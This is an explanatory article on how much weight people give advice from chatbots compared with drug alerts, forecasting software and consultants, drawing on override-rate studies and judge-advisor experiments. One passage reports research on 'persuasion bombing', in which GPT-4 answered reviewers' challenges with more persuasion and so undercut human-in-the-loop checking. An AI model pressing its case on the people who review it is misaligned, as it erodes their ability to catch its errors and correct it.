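# Chatbot advice compared with earlier clinical and business decision support

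## Kinds of decision support and how the weight of advice is measured

Decision support is any tool or service that gives advice but leaves the final decision to a person. Doctors and managers have used it for decades. Hospital software warns a doctor that two prescribed drugs interact, a forecasting package predicts next month's sales for a planner, and a consulting firm tells a board which division to sell. People ignored or adjusted much of this advice and trusted some of it too much. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, doctors and managers have also asked chatbots for advice. A chatbot is a language model, an AI system trained on text, that people use by conversing with it in ordinary language.

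It is hard to tell whether chatbot advice carries more weight than earlier kinds of decision support did, partly because researchers in different fields have measured different things, and most of their results can't be compared. Hospitals count the warnings that doctors dismiss. Psychologists measure how far a person's estimate moves after hearing someone else's. People who study consultants mostly use surveys and interviews.

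### Six kinds of adviser

A rule-based alert is a warning that software shows when an order or a record meets a fixed condition, such as two interacting drugs on one prescription. Diagnostic consultation programs take the symptoms and test results a doctor enters and list diseases that could explain them. A spreadsheet gives advice only in a loose sense, since it calculates the results of the manager's own assumptions and formulas. Forecasting software fits a statistical model to past figures and projects them forward. Consultants are outside experts whom a company pays to study a problem and recommend something. The table compares all of these with chatbots. Its last column is approximate because contracts and liability law differ between countries.

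| Adviser | Who starts the exchange | Range of questions | Form of the output | Can it answer back? | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based alert | The software | One fixed condition per rule | A short warning, sometimes with a suggested change | No | The prescriber, and the hospital that chose the rules |
| Diagnostic consultation program | The doctor | Diagnosis, often within one branch of medicine | A list of possible diseases, usually ranked | A little: some programs request more findings or display the rule they applied | The doctor |
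| Spreadsheet | The manager | Anything the user can put into formulas | Numbers and charts | No, but the user can change an assumption and recalculate | The manager, and whoever built the sheet |
| Forecasting software | The planner, or a scheduled run | Future values of a series, such as sales | A number, often with a range | No, but the user can overwrite the number | The planner |
| Consultant | The client | Broad, within the contract | Reports, presentations, conversation | Yes | The client for the decision; the consultant under the contract |
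| Chatbot | Usually the user | Almost anything a person can put into words | Prose, tables, code, numbers | Yes, at once | The user for the decision; the developer's share is often unsettled |

A chatbot is closer to a consultant than to any earlier software in the range of questions it can take and in its ability to reply to the user. But it costs the user little or nothing, and price seems to affect how much weight people give advice. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) examined 143 studies from psychology and management in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. They reported that people gave more weight to advice they had to pay for, probably because they took the price as a sign of quality.

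The rows also describe typical uses, and the same technology can belong in a different row when it is used differently. If a hospital builds a chatbot's language model into its records system so that comments appear while the doctor types, the advice reaches the doctor the way an alert does.

### On-request and unrequested advice

On-request advice has to be asked for, as with diagnostic programs, consultants and most chatbot sessions. Unrequested advice appears on the screen whether or not anyone wanted it, and alerts are the standard example.

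A figure for how often people follow advice means something different depending on whether they asked for it. In the studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, people sought more advice when the task was difficult or the situation uncertain, and they also gave advice more weight when the task was difficult. If doctors who chose to consult a program often follow its advice, that partly reflects how unsure they were to begin with. Alerts, by contrast, also reach confident doctors, including those who have already checked the interaction and decided to accept it.

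Unrequested advice interrupts people who don't need it, while advice given only on request never reaches people who are wrong but sure they are right. People may also resist advice they didn't ask for. Kämmer and colleagues list this as one possible reason that people in experiments make too little use of advice. Participants in most laboratory studies have no say in whether they receive advice, so in this respect the typical experiment is more like an alert than a chat.

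### Counting dismissed alerts

The override rate is the share of alerts that the user dismisses without doing what they advise. If a system shows 1,000 alerts in a week and doctors dismiss 900, the override rate is 90%. The adherence rate is the share that doctors acted on, in this case 10%. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, calculated both rates over all the alerts shown, as is usual.

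Even this simple count depends on how an override is defined. A doctor may cancel an order when the warning appears and enter the same order again an hour later. The log at the moment of the alert would show that the doctor complied. Earlier work by the team behind *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* had used that definition, but the team dropped it after noticing that many physicians later prescribed the drug anyway. The paper counted an override if the same patient got the identical prescription within 48 hours. Two hospitals whose doctors behave identically could report different override rates just because they use different definitions.

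The override rate also depends on how many pointless alerts the system shows. In the earlier example, doctors dismissed 900 of 1,000 alerts. If the hospital switches off the rules that produced 600 of those dismissed alerts, doctors dismiss 300 of the remaining 400, and the override rate drops from 90% to 75%. But they still act on the same 100 alerts as before and are no easier to persuade.

### The judge-advisor experiment

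Psychologists usually study advice with a procedure they call the judge-advisor system. A participant (the "judge") answers a question, sees an answer from an adviser, and then answers again. Because the experimenter has both of the participant's answers, the change between them shows how much the advice moved the person. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked people to guess how many people were in a photograph. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images, others that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first two of their three experiments the advice was always the correct number, whatever the label, so any difference between the groups came from the label. (People moved further when they thought an algorithm was advising them, more so on hard pictures.)

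The standard result of such an experiment is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager expects to sell 100 units next month, the forecasting software predicts 140, and the manager settles on 112. The manager moved 12 of the 40 units toward the software's forecast, so the weight of advice is 12/40, or 0.3. It would be 0 if the manager had stayed at 100 and 1 if the manager had moved to 140. Himmelstein (2022) writes the same relation with the final estimate as a weighted average of the advice and the initial estimate, which here is 0.3 × 140 + 0.7 × 100 = 112.

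The weight cannot be calculated when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. When the two are very close, a small change can produce an extreme weight. For example, someone who starts at 138, hears 140 and ends at 144 has a weight of 3. Someone who moves away from the advice has a negative weight. Researchers usually limit extreme values, most often at 1. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, set the limit at 5 because their participants were stating how sure they were of an answer and could reasonably end up surer than the adviser. Averages from studies with different limits therefore do not measure quite the same quantity.

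The formula also does not measure changes in confidence. A person can hear the advice, leave the estimate at 100, and feel much more certain of it. The weight of advice is then 0, although the advice had an effect. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* distinguishes revisions of a single best guess from revisions of the probabilities that people attach to all the possible answers, and criticizes earlier research for looking only at the former.

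### What an average weight can hide

An average weight of 0.3 can arise when everyone moves about 30% of the way toward the advice, or when 30% of people adopt it completely and 70% ignore it. In the sales example, the average forecast is 112 whether all hundred managers settle on 112 or thirty say 140 and seventy say 100. But the consequences can be very different. If true demand turns out to be 100 and a branch gets into trouble only when it over-orders by more than 20 units, no branch suffers in the first case and thirty do in the second.

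Himmelstein, following earlier work by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, describes weights as typically clustering at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Some people choose between their own view and the adviser's, and others average the two. In the first study in Ilan Yaniv's *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), the mean weight was 0.27, but 58% of the individual weights were low (up to about 0.3), 20% were in the middle and 22% were high (about 0.7 or more).

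Vodrahalli and colleagues used a two-stage model in which a person decides whether to use the advice, then how much to change their answer. They gave more than 1,100 online participants tasks such as dating a painting or spotting sarcasm in a forum post, with identical advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI. Depending on the task, people changed 34% to 54.5% of their answers. They did so more often with the AI label for paintings, city photographs and income levels, and more often with the human label for sarcasm. When they did change an answer, the label had no detectable effect on the size of the change. The average weight of advice can therefore rise because fewer people disregard it or because it persuades each person more, and the mean alone does not show which.

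### People discount advice

People in these experiments give their own first estimate more weight than the adviser's. *Seeking advice* describes this underweighting of other people's estimates as the most consistent finding in the field. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called it egocentric discounting. They also found that an adviser's reputation forms quickly and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, reviewed the early research, in which discounting was already a regular finding. Kämmer and colleagues reviewed the later literature and reported that, in estimation tasks, people move on average about one-third of the way from their first estimate to the advice.

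In Yaniv's first study, giving advice too little weight reduced accuracy only slightly. Thirty students guessed the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, then saw another student's guess and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, so giving both guesses equal weight would have been sensible, but 28 of the 30 participants gave the advice an average weight below 0.5. From the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weights would have averaged 0.44. Participants' average error fell from 56.2 years to 44.8 after they saw the advice, and raising every weight by 0.17, the average shortfall, would have improved accuracy by only another few per cent. Considering a second opinion at all helped more than weighting it correctly would have, which is one reason why an adviser's influence depends on how many decisions it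 reaches as well as on its weight in each.

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. This fits the finding that better-informed participants, who had more reasons of their own to recall, gave advice less weight (0.20, against 0.33 for the less informed). The explanation is relevant to chatbots because they can give reasons at length, whereas Yaniv's students saw only a number. Kämmer and colleagues also list other possible explanations: fear of looking incompetent, anticipated regret, distrust of the adviser, and a failure to appreciate how much averaging helps.

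A weight of one-third is no constant of nature, and several conditions that shift it differ systematically between old and new kinds of decision support:

- Distance. Among the better-informed participants in Yaniv's second study, the weight fell from 0.33 for advice close to their own guess to 0.17 for advice far from it. The researchers behind *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* think that such studies gave an incomplete picture, and Kämmer and colleagues cite several experiments in which advice at a middling distance had the most influence. Either way, comparing two advisers is only fair if their advice lies about equally far from what people already believed.
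- Type of task. Discounting is weaker when people choose between options than when they estimate a quantity. Much clinical advice concerns a choice, to prescribe or not to prescribe.
- Whether there is a first estimate. Kämmer and colleagues report several experiments in which people who had not first made an estimate of their own ended up closer to the adviser's.

The last of these matters most for chatbots. The judge-advisor procedure requires participants to give an answer before they see the advice. A manager who asks a chatbot "what should we charge for this?" may have no initial figure in mind, and without one the weight of advice can't be calculated. The experiments probably understate the influence of advice that arrives before the user has formed a view.

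### Why the two measures do not convert into each other

An average weight of advice equals the adherence rate if everyone either follows the advice completely or ignores it, as with the 30% of managers who adopted the forecast above. Otherwise, an override rate of 90% and a weight of advice of 0.3 do not imply that people take chatbots, or advisers in a laboratory, three times as seriously as alerts. An override rate records only whether people followed the advice, while the weight of advice measures how far they moved toward it. A doctor who responds to an alert by keeping the drug but halving the dose and ordering a blood test has partly followed the advice, but counts as overriding it if the definition requires doing what the alert suggested. Under the same definition, a manager who moves from 100 to 112 would count as having overridden the software.

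Experiments and alert studies also use different denominators. In an experiment, every piece of advice is about a question the participant has just worked on. An alert count includes duplicates, warnings about risks the doctor already knew of, and warnings that did not apply to the patient. There is usually no record of what the doctor thought before starting to type, only of the partly entered order. Participants in experiments are students or online workers spending a few minutes for a small bonus, while alerts go to clinicians in the middle of a shift.

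Researchers often have no figure for the weight of consultants' advice. Of the studies Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, 81.8% used laboratory experiments and 22.4% used field data (a few used both). The field studies mostly examined whom executives turn to for advice, and when, in decisions that could take months. They seldom recorded the first estimate needed to calculate the weight of advice.

### Whether the advice deserved to be followed

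A high override rate can be good or bad, depending on whether the alerts were right. The weight of advice has the same defect, since moving 30% of the way towards a wrong answer gets the same score as moving 30% of the way towards the right one. It would be more useful to measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Careful doctors using a bad alert system can have the same override rate as careless doctors using a good one, so judging whether overrides were justified takes a separate investigation. In the kidney-drug study, a researcher read the records behind 300 overrides, and an attending physician then reviewed each case to decide whether the override was clinically justified. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, separately assessed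 whether the system should have shown the alert and whether the doctor was right to override it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) also treats how often doctors override alerts and how often they are right to do so as different questions.

When a decision has a right answer, researchers can count how many decisions changed from wrong to right after the advice, and how many changed from right to wrong. Suppose two doctors check the same 100 scans for a tumour. Each gets 60 right alone, and the software gets 80 right. Each doctor disagrees with the software on 40 scans, of which the software is right on 30 and the doctor on 10. Each doctor then switches to the software's answer on 22 of those 40 scans.

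| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from wrong to right | 18 | 12 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Share of disagreements in which the doctor switched | 55% | 55% |
| Final decisions that match the software | 82 | 82 |
| Final decisions that are right | 74 | 62 |

Doctor B gave up every correct answer that the software contradicted, and gained almost nothing from the advice. The two middle rows show the switch fraction and the agreement fraction, and neither distinguishes the two doctors. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this criticism of both measures in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. The formulas in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) do distinguish them. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched when they were initially wrong and the advice was right, which was 18 of 30 times for Doctor A and 12 of 30 for Doctor B. Relative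 self-reliance is how often the person kept their answer when they were initially right and the advice was wrong, which was 6 of 10 times for Doctor A and never for Doctor B. These formulas leave out the 50 scans on which doctor and software were both right from the start, because agreement there doesn't show whether the doctor can tell good advice from bad.

Doctor B's ten lost answers are examples of automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. None of the measures described so far covers the second kind of error, because there was no alert to override or advice to weigh.

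Separating the results for right and wrong advice can change what an experiment appears to have found. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the results show no sign that the explanations helped people spot errors. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is no measurable difference. The effect of explanations on following the advice also did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

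*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes reliance graded by outcome from reliance graded by strategy. If a doctor follows a program with an excellent record and it makes one of its rare mistakes, the doctor fails by outcome but arguably chose the best strategy. The distinction matters more as advisers improve, because a person who blindly follows a very good adviser will be right nearly all the time, and there will be few wrong answers to test whether that person could have caught one.

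*Understanding and attenuating decision bias in the use of model advice* (2006) recommends that a person rely on the model for the factors it already includes and concentrate on what only the person knows. A planner who has just heard that a big customer is leaving should depart from the software's forecast, perhaps by a lot, and a low weight of advice would then be a sign of competence. Next month's sales figures will show whether the planner's estimate or the software's forecast was closer. Many decisions that people bring to consultants and chatbots can't be checked this way. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer. A decision to enter a new market is only slightly easier to check, since the company learns years later how its choice went and never learns how the alternative would have gone.

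## Three views on whether chatbot advice carries more weight

On the added-weight view, chatbot advice influences people more than earlier decision support did because of what the chatbot is and how it talks. When people can't check advice against its outcome, they judge it by other signs, such as how knowledgeable the adviser sounds. Chatbots sound knowledgeable about almost everything, so some researchers conclude that people will accept advice from a chatbot that they would have overridden in earlier software. On the continuity view, people ignore and discount chatbot advice as they did advice from earlier tools, and the same friction gets in the way of using it. On the delivery view, the weight of advice depends mainly on timing, workflow, false alarms and incentives, regardless of what produces it.

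Hardly anyone who defends these positions uses these names for them. Management researchers came to the subject by watching consultants check a chatbot's work, computer scientists by asking how fast AI will change the economy, and clinicians by trying to get colleagues to use new software. Some of the predictions below therefore go beyond what they wrote.

### The added-weight view

One argument is that chatbot advice carries more weight because it sounds authoritative and gives detail, which a two-line drug alert does not. People who explain a subject clearly and in detail usually know it, so readers take clear, detailed writing as a sign of competence. But a language model can write just as clearly when it is wrong. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) had executives forecast a share price after consulting either ChatGPT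 or their peers. Parra-Moyano and colleagues think ChatGPT's "authoritative voice" and the detail of its answers probably explain its influence.

Another premise is that a single chatbot does many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, explaining tax rules and suggesting diagnoses. Someone who has found it good at letters may also trust it on diagnoses, where they are less able to judge the answer. Hospital staff learn how far to trust the interaction alerts and the diagnostic program separately, because each tool has its own track record.

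A chatbot's answers also fit the user's case. An alert shows every doctor much the same text, while a chatbot can tailor its reply to the patient's age, recent failed treatments and the doctor's concerns. It could also tailor its reply to the user's personality. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a framework by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz for studying how generative AI collects personal information and uses it to tailor messages to people's personalities, preferences and needs. People who discuss their work and plans with a chatbot volunteer much of that information.

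The most developed part of the argument is about what happens when users object. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues studied management consultants who were checking advice from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. Companies often answer worries about AI errors by promising to keep a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the output before anyone acts on it. Reviewers ask questions and point out inconsistencies, which works if the answers are straightforward. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers argue that GPT-4 instead responded with more persuasion, so every attempt to check an answer exposed the reviewer to more arguments for it. They call this persuasion bombing. Lifshitz concludes that the whole human-in-the-loop arrangement "is compromised". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers'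 article, adds that large volumes of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their expert judgment.

These premises imply that the habit of overriding software won't carry over to chatbots. A user can dismiss an alert with one click, but a chatbot replies to objections, and the user then has to find a flaw in the reply. Akshita Joshi, one of the researchers, says in Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion-Bombing You?* that arguments that sound rigorous, credible and warm are hard to detect as persuasion and hard to resist. To counter this, Randazzo and colleagues advise users to check facts outside the chat, and companies to run separate "judge" models that criticize the first model's output.

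The argument has a gap, though, because users may not give in when a challenged chatbot produces more arguments. Randazzo thinks people are persuaded or worn down, but a pushy reply might also put an expert off. Two of the premises are also in tension. Lifshitz describes systems like GPT-4 as anchoring on the user's first input and affirming it. Advice that starts from what the user already believes can't change the user's mind much, though it may make the user more certain.

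People who hold this view expect users to trust chatbot advice too much, while others expect users to neglect it. John Halamka, president of Mayo Clinic Platform, thinks people trust large language models too much, according to the episode notes of Practical AI in Healthcare, a podcast on medical computing. In the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers’ judgement unless used carefully*, a team led from the university, including Professor Lindebaum, suggests that managers are most likely to hand over too much of their thinking when they are under intense time pressure and use the chatbot as a shortcut. They may then stop asking important questions or seeking other perspectives.

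### The continuity view

People have predicted for decades that computers will take over medical judgment. Charles Safran, who later led clinical informatics at a Boston hospital, recalls on the same podcast that in 1973 he wrote programs for a group at MIT that expected a computer doctor by 2000. On the continuity view, such forecasts fail because forecasters focus on what the software can do and overlook everything else that has to change before people act on it.

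Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the general case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into stages. Someone has to turn the method into a product, people have to learn to use it well, and organizations have to rearrange their work around it. Each stage limits how quickly AI can affect society, and a better model doesn't remove the limits at the later stages. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers, which took decades.

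They expect even slower change where errors could do serious harm, because some faults appear only in use. They cite a tool from Epic, a company that makes hospital record software, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In testing, the model had data on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. It performed far worse in hospitals than in those tests and gave doctors a large number of false alerts.

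Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, apply the argument to doctors who consult chatbots. They think it is reasonable to ask a chatbot for a second opinion, since even unreliable AI helps people find errors. They expect the great majority of doctors to know that this is different from handing over the decision, which malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage. Narayanan and Justin Curl discuss a related argument about lawyers in Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues (2026), *Why AI Won’t Revolutionize Law (At Least Not Yet)*, where the obstacle is again the structure of the profession.

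This is a theory of how technologies spread, so it has to be extended to cover how much weight people give advice. The extended theory predicts that chatbot advice will have little influence, for two reasons. Doctors will make many decisions without consulting the chatbot, because they have a queue of patients and no habit of asking. When they do ask, they have good reason to discount the reply, because they will answer for any mistake. The theory also predicts that the hurried manager who relies on the chatbot in Lindebaum's account would not open it at all.

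Writers on medical computing have long made similar points about hospital software. A chapter on deployment in the National Academy of Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2022) reminds hospital leaders that an estimated half of information technology projects in the commercial sector fail. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) treat the gap between research and practice as unsolved and argue that AI must support doctors' reasoning to close it.

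Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to the argument as models have improved. They never claimed that capabilities would stall, so a more capable model doesn't refute them. In a July 2026 conference talk, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the framework in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, but the speed of human and organizational change to limit the transformation of society more than capabilities do. They also criticize people who use such bottlenecks as a reason to protect existing professions from change.

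A hospital had to buy and install earlier tools such as alert systems, but a doctor can open a chatbot on a phone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new capabilities now reach users immediately, and that not using AI has become something of an active choice. They think this has made adoption only slightly faster, because people still take a long time to change how they work.

They also doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, lists their predictions about persuasion and forecasting among those that events have falsified or soon will. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, describes the same disagreement at a dinner. She argued that regulation and clinical trials hold back medicine more than a shortage of intelligence does, and an AI company employee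 answered that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive".

This dispute settles less about advice than it may seem to. A chatbot could be less persuasive than a trained human and still influence doctors far more than an alert does, since alerts are barely designed to persuade. Even a chatbot that wins debates may have no effect on a doctor who never opens it.

### The delivery view

Human-factors researchers study how people work with equipment under real conditions. Many of them, like many designers of decision support, would first consider when advice arrives. Born, Schwarz and colleagues, in *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making* (2024), offer an explanation of why timing matters in an emergency department. Doctors there begin by recognizing patterns and running through memorized checklists. They are taking in so much information at this stage that one more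 alert gets little attention, though a doctor who is unsure may look something up. Once they have a working diagnosis, they reason more deliberately about treatment and have less new information to absorb, so they are more likely to pay attention to an alert. Born and colleagues therefore expect on-request information to work better early in a visit and unrequested alerts to work better later. Their explanation does not depend on whether a fixed rule or a language model wrote the alert.

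False alarms are another concern, because a doctor who has seen twenty pointless warnings has a sensible reason to skip the twenty-first, even if it is right. Epic's sepsis tool is an example here too, though the lesson differs from the one Narayanan and Kapoor draw. Bjarnason, in *AI in healthcare*, discusses a health system where the tool produced about 30 false alarms for every real case and was essentially unusable as its vendor had designed it. It became useful when the health system sent the alarms to a dedicated team instead of the treating doctors, and the team decided whom to alert. The software was still flawed, but the people who had to act on its warnings now heard from colleagues who had already checked them.

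Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement for language models in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. They deployed a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reviews clinicians' notes in a chain of Kenyan clinics. They argue that the main obstacle for health AI is now the "model-implementation gap", the distance between what models can do and what happens in clinics, rather than a lack of better models.

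Their reasons are practical. Feedback is useless if it arrives before the clinician has finished writing, and awkward if it arrives once the patient is on the way to the pharmacy, because the clinician would have to take back a plan they had already explained. The team also chose speed over the finer judgment of slower "reasoning" models, since a late answer would have gone unused. If the threshold for a serious warning is too low, clinicians start to ignore warnings. Managers matter too. Respected colleagues explained the tool, and each clinician learned how often they had left serious warnings unresolved compared with their peers.

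Others in medicine put similar stress on management. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, holds that the effective use of AI in clinics depends on a workforce ready to use it safely as well as on the technology. Brian Fengler, an emergency physician who co-founded a company that supplies doctors with evidence and performance data, argues on Practical AI in Healthcare that one figure a week, shown next to colleagues' results, changes how physicians practise. (He has a commercial interest in this being true, as OpenAI, which funded the Kenyan study and helped analyse it, has in the success of its models.)

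On this view, identical advice can be followed in one hospital and ignored in the next. Poorly timed comments from a language model should do as badly as any other poorly timed alert, and a simple rule that fires rarely and at the right time should do well.

Incentives, however, make it harder to judge how much weight advice carries. If managers can see who ignores a warning, clinicians may comply to protect their standing, even if the warning didn't convince them. The override rate then falls although the advice is no more persuasive, and clinicians are under the same pressure to comply when the warning is wrong.

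Korom and colleagues also do not fully hold this view, because they name a capable model as one of three conditions for success, along with design that fits the clinic's work and active support from managers. The clinics' earlier rule-based system covered only some common conditions, whereas a language model can comment on almost any visit. A better model can also make fewer irrelevant comments. In that case, the language model changes how much people follow the advice through its coverage and accuracy rather than its eloquence.

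### Where the views part

The views give different answers on four points that evidence can address.

| Point | Added-weight view | Continuity view | Delivery view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much weight did earlier tools have? | Little, because they were narrow and could not argue | Little, because of liability, habit and lack of time | Anything from almost none to a great deal, depending on delivery |
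| Does a language model do better in the same channel? | Yes | Hardly | Only if it raises fewer false alarms or covers more cases |
| Can users separate good advice from bad? | Poorly, because both read equally well | Mostly, because professionals check what they must answer for | It depends on whether they have time to check |
| Do wording, persuasion or breadth add weight? | Yes | Little, next to the limits on use | Little, once timing and accuracy are equal |

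Whether chatbot advice carries more weight than earlier decision support depends on which earlier kind it is compared with. If advice carries more weight when the adviser is fluent, covers many subjects, tailors the advice and argues back, consultants should have had much of that influence long before chatbots existed. A chatbot that influences decisions more than drug alerts do may still have no more influence than a consulting firm.

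Comparing a language model with a rule in the same channel means changing only what generates the advice. Hospitals rarely do this. They tend to introduce the new model along with a new screen, training sessions and a manager who wants the project to work. The hosts of Practical AI in Healthcare asked Fengler how you know, when the numbers improve, that you caused it. Even in a clean comparison, people might follow the language model more often simply because it was right more often.

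The concern behind the added-weight view is that people will also follow a chatbot more when it is wrong, so it matters whether they can tell good advice from bad. Only experiments that include wrong advice can test whether this concern is justified.

The effect of wording is fairly easy to isolate, since researchers can present the same recommendation tersely or fluently. They can also compare a chatbot that defends its answer with one that states it once. The effect of breadth is harder to isolate because it supposedly builds up over months, as someone uses one tool for many kinds of work and comes to trust it. A half-hour experiment with a single task would miss it.

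## How often clinicians followed alerts and diagnostic programs

Doctors have dismissed most of the drug alerts that researchers have counted, and few doctors ever used the early diagnostic programs. These findings don't prove that older software had little influence, because many of the dismissed alerts did not apply to the patient, and decision support still changed care a little in controlled trials.

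### From the order to the override

Suppose a doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, for a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and can lead to bleeding. As the doctor enters the order, the software checks the new drug against each of the patient's current drugs in a database of known interactions. The database grades interactions by severity, and the hospital decides which grades trigger a warning. This pair qualifies, so a box opens on top of the order. If the alert is interruptive, the doctor must respond to it before continuing.

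When an alert warns that an antibiotic interacts with warfarin, the doctor can cancel the antibiotic, change the warfarin, or override the alert with a click. Many systems require doctors who override an alert to choose a reason from a menu. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, a study of ten American sites, found 177 different reasons on these menus. One site offered 3 and another 100, and many sites listed reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions.

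An alert can be wrong for a patient because the drug list is out of date or because the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble. Doctors often gave the second explanation in the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed. Experts also disagree about which interactions are serious. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues report in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* that a few vendors supply the databases behind most American alerts, and that earlier studies found wide disagreement about what counts as a major interaction.

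### Override rates

In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled the published studies of drug-interaction alerts and calculated that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. In the 34 studies that Villa Zapata and colleagues collected, rates ranged from 55% to 98%. The largest covers more than three million alerts at ten American sites, where clinicians overrode 91%. These 34 studies show no sign of improvement over time. The override rate was 88% in the oldest, from 2002, and 96% in the newest, from 2020, though the two come from different hospitals.

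Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014) studied one large teaching hospital system in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*. Over four days, 461 physicians entered 18,354 medication orders and saw 2,455 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. They overrode 2,280 of the alerts, or 93%, even though staff had already worked hard to tune the commercial alert software and reduce the number of warnings. Experienced doctors and trainees overrode alerts at about the same rate, so inexperience does not explain the high rate.

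*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018) found that clinicians at another teaching hospital, with 793 beds, overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert. It was 98% for duplicate-drug warnings, 96.5% for allergy warnings, and only 2.2% for advice to substitute a drug because of the patient's poor kidney function. The system was old and built in-house, so these exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

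Some of the doctors who overrode alerts may have been following the advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports 6,551 overrides among 7,098 interaction alerts in a Saudi hospital, a rate of 92.2%. The most common reason given was "will monitor as recommended", at 33% of overrides, and another 27.1% were marked "will adjust the dose as recommended". If the doctors did what they said, they kept the drug and took the precaution in about 60% of overrides. The selected reasons are weak evidence that they did, because picking one from the menu is also the quickest way to close the alert.

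### Where doctors overrode less

Primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals screened their interaction alerts to remove the less important ones. Doctors there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, according to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which is about twice the pooled figure. Of 496 overrides that the researchers checked, 68.2% were appropriate, even though they drew the sample from the 62 clinicians who overrode the most. (Villa Zapata and colleagues also list a later analysis with the same number of alerts, from the same state and period, and an override rate of 55% instead of 60%. Differences in how researchers count could account for the gap.)

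Software can filter out many more alerts if it uses the patient's own test results. One hospital began to take each patient's latest potassium level into account in its alerts about drug combinations that raise potassium. In a before-and-after study, the number of alerts fell from 1,461 to 89, and the share that doctors accepted rose from 24.4% to 87.6%. The total number accepted fell from about 360 to roughly 80, and whether patients were better off depends on how many of those 280 or so additional alerts had mattered.

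The third exception, a Taiwanese system called MedGuard, looks less impressive on inspection. It warns when a drug does not fit the patient's recorded diseases. Poly, Islam and Li, in *Clinical Usefulness of Drug-Disease Interaction Alerts from a Clinical Decision Support System*, found that it raised alerts on only 2.67% of prescriptions at a Taipei hospital and that doctors overrode just 38.7% of them. But the study counts an alert as accepted even if the doctor left the prescription unchanged. Added together, the department figures show that doctors changed the drug after 72 of the 1,409 alerts, or about 5%. The researchers were affiliated with the company that makes MedGuard.

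### What a 93% override rate can hide

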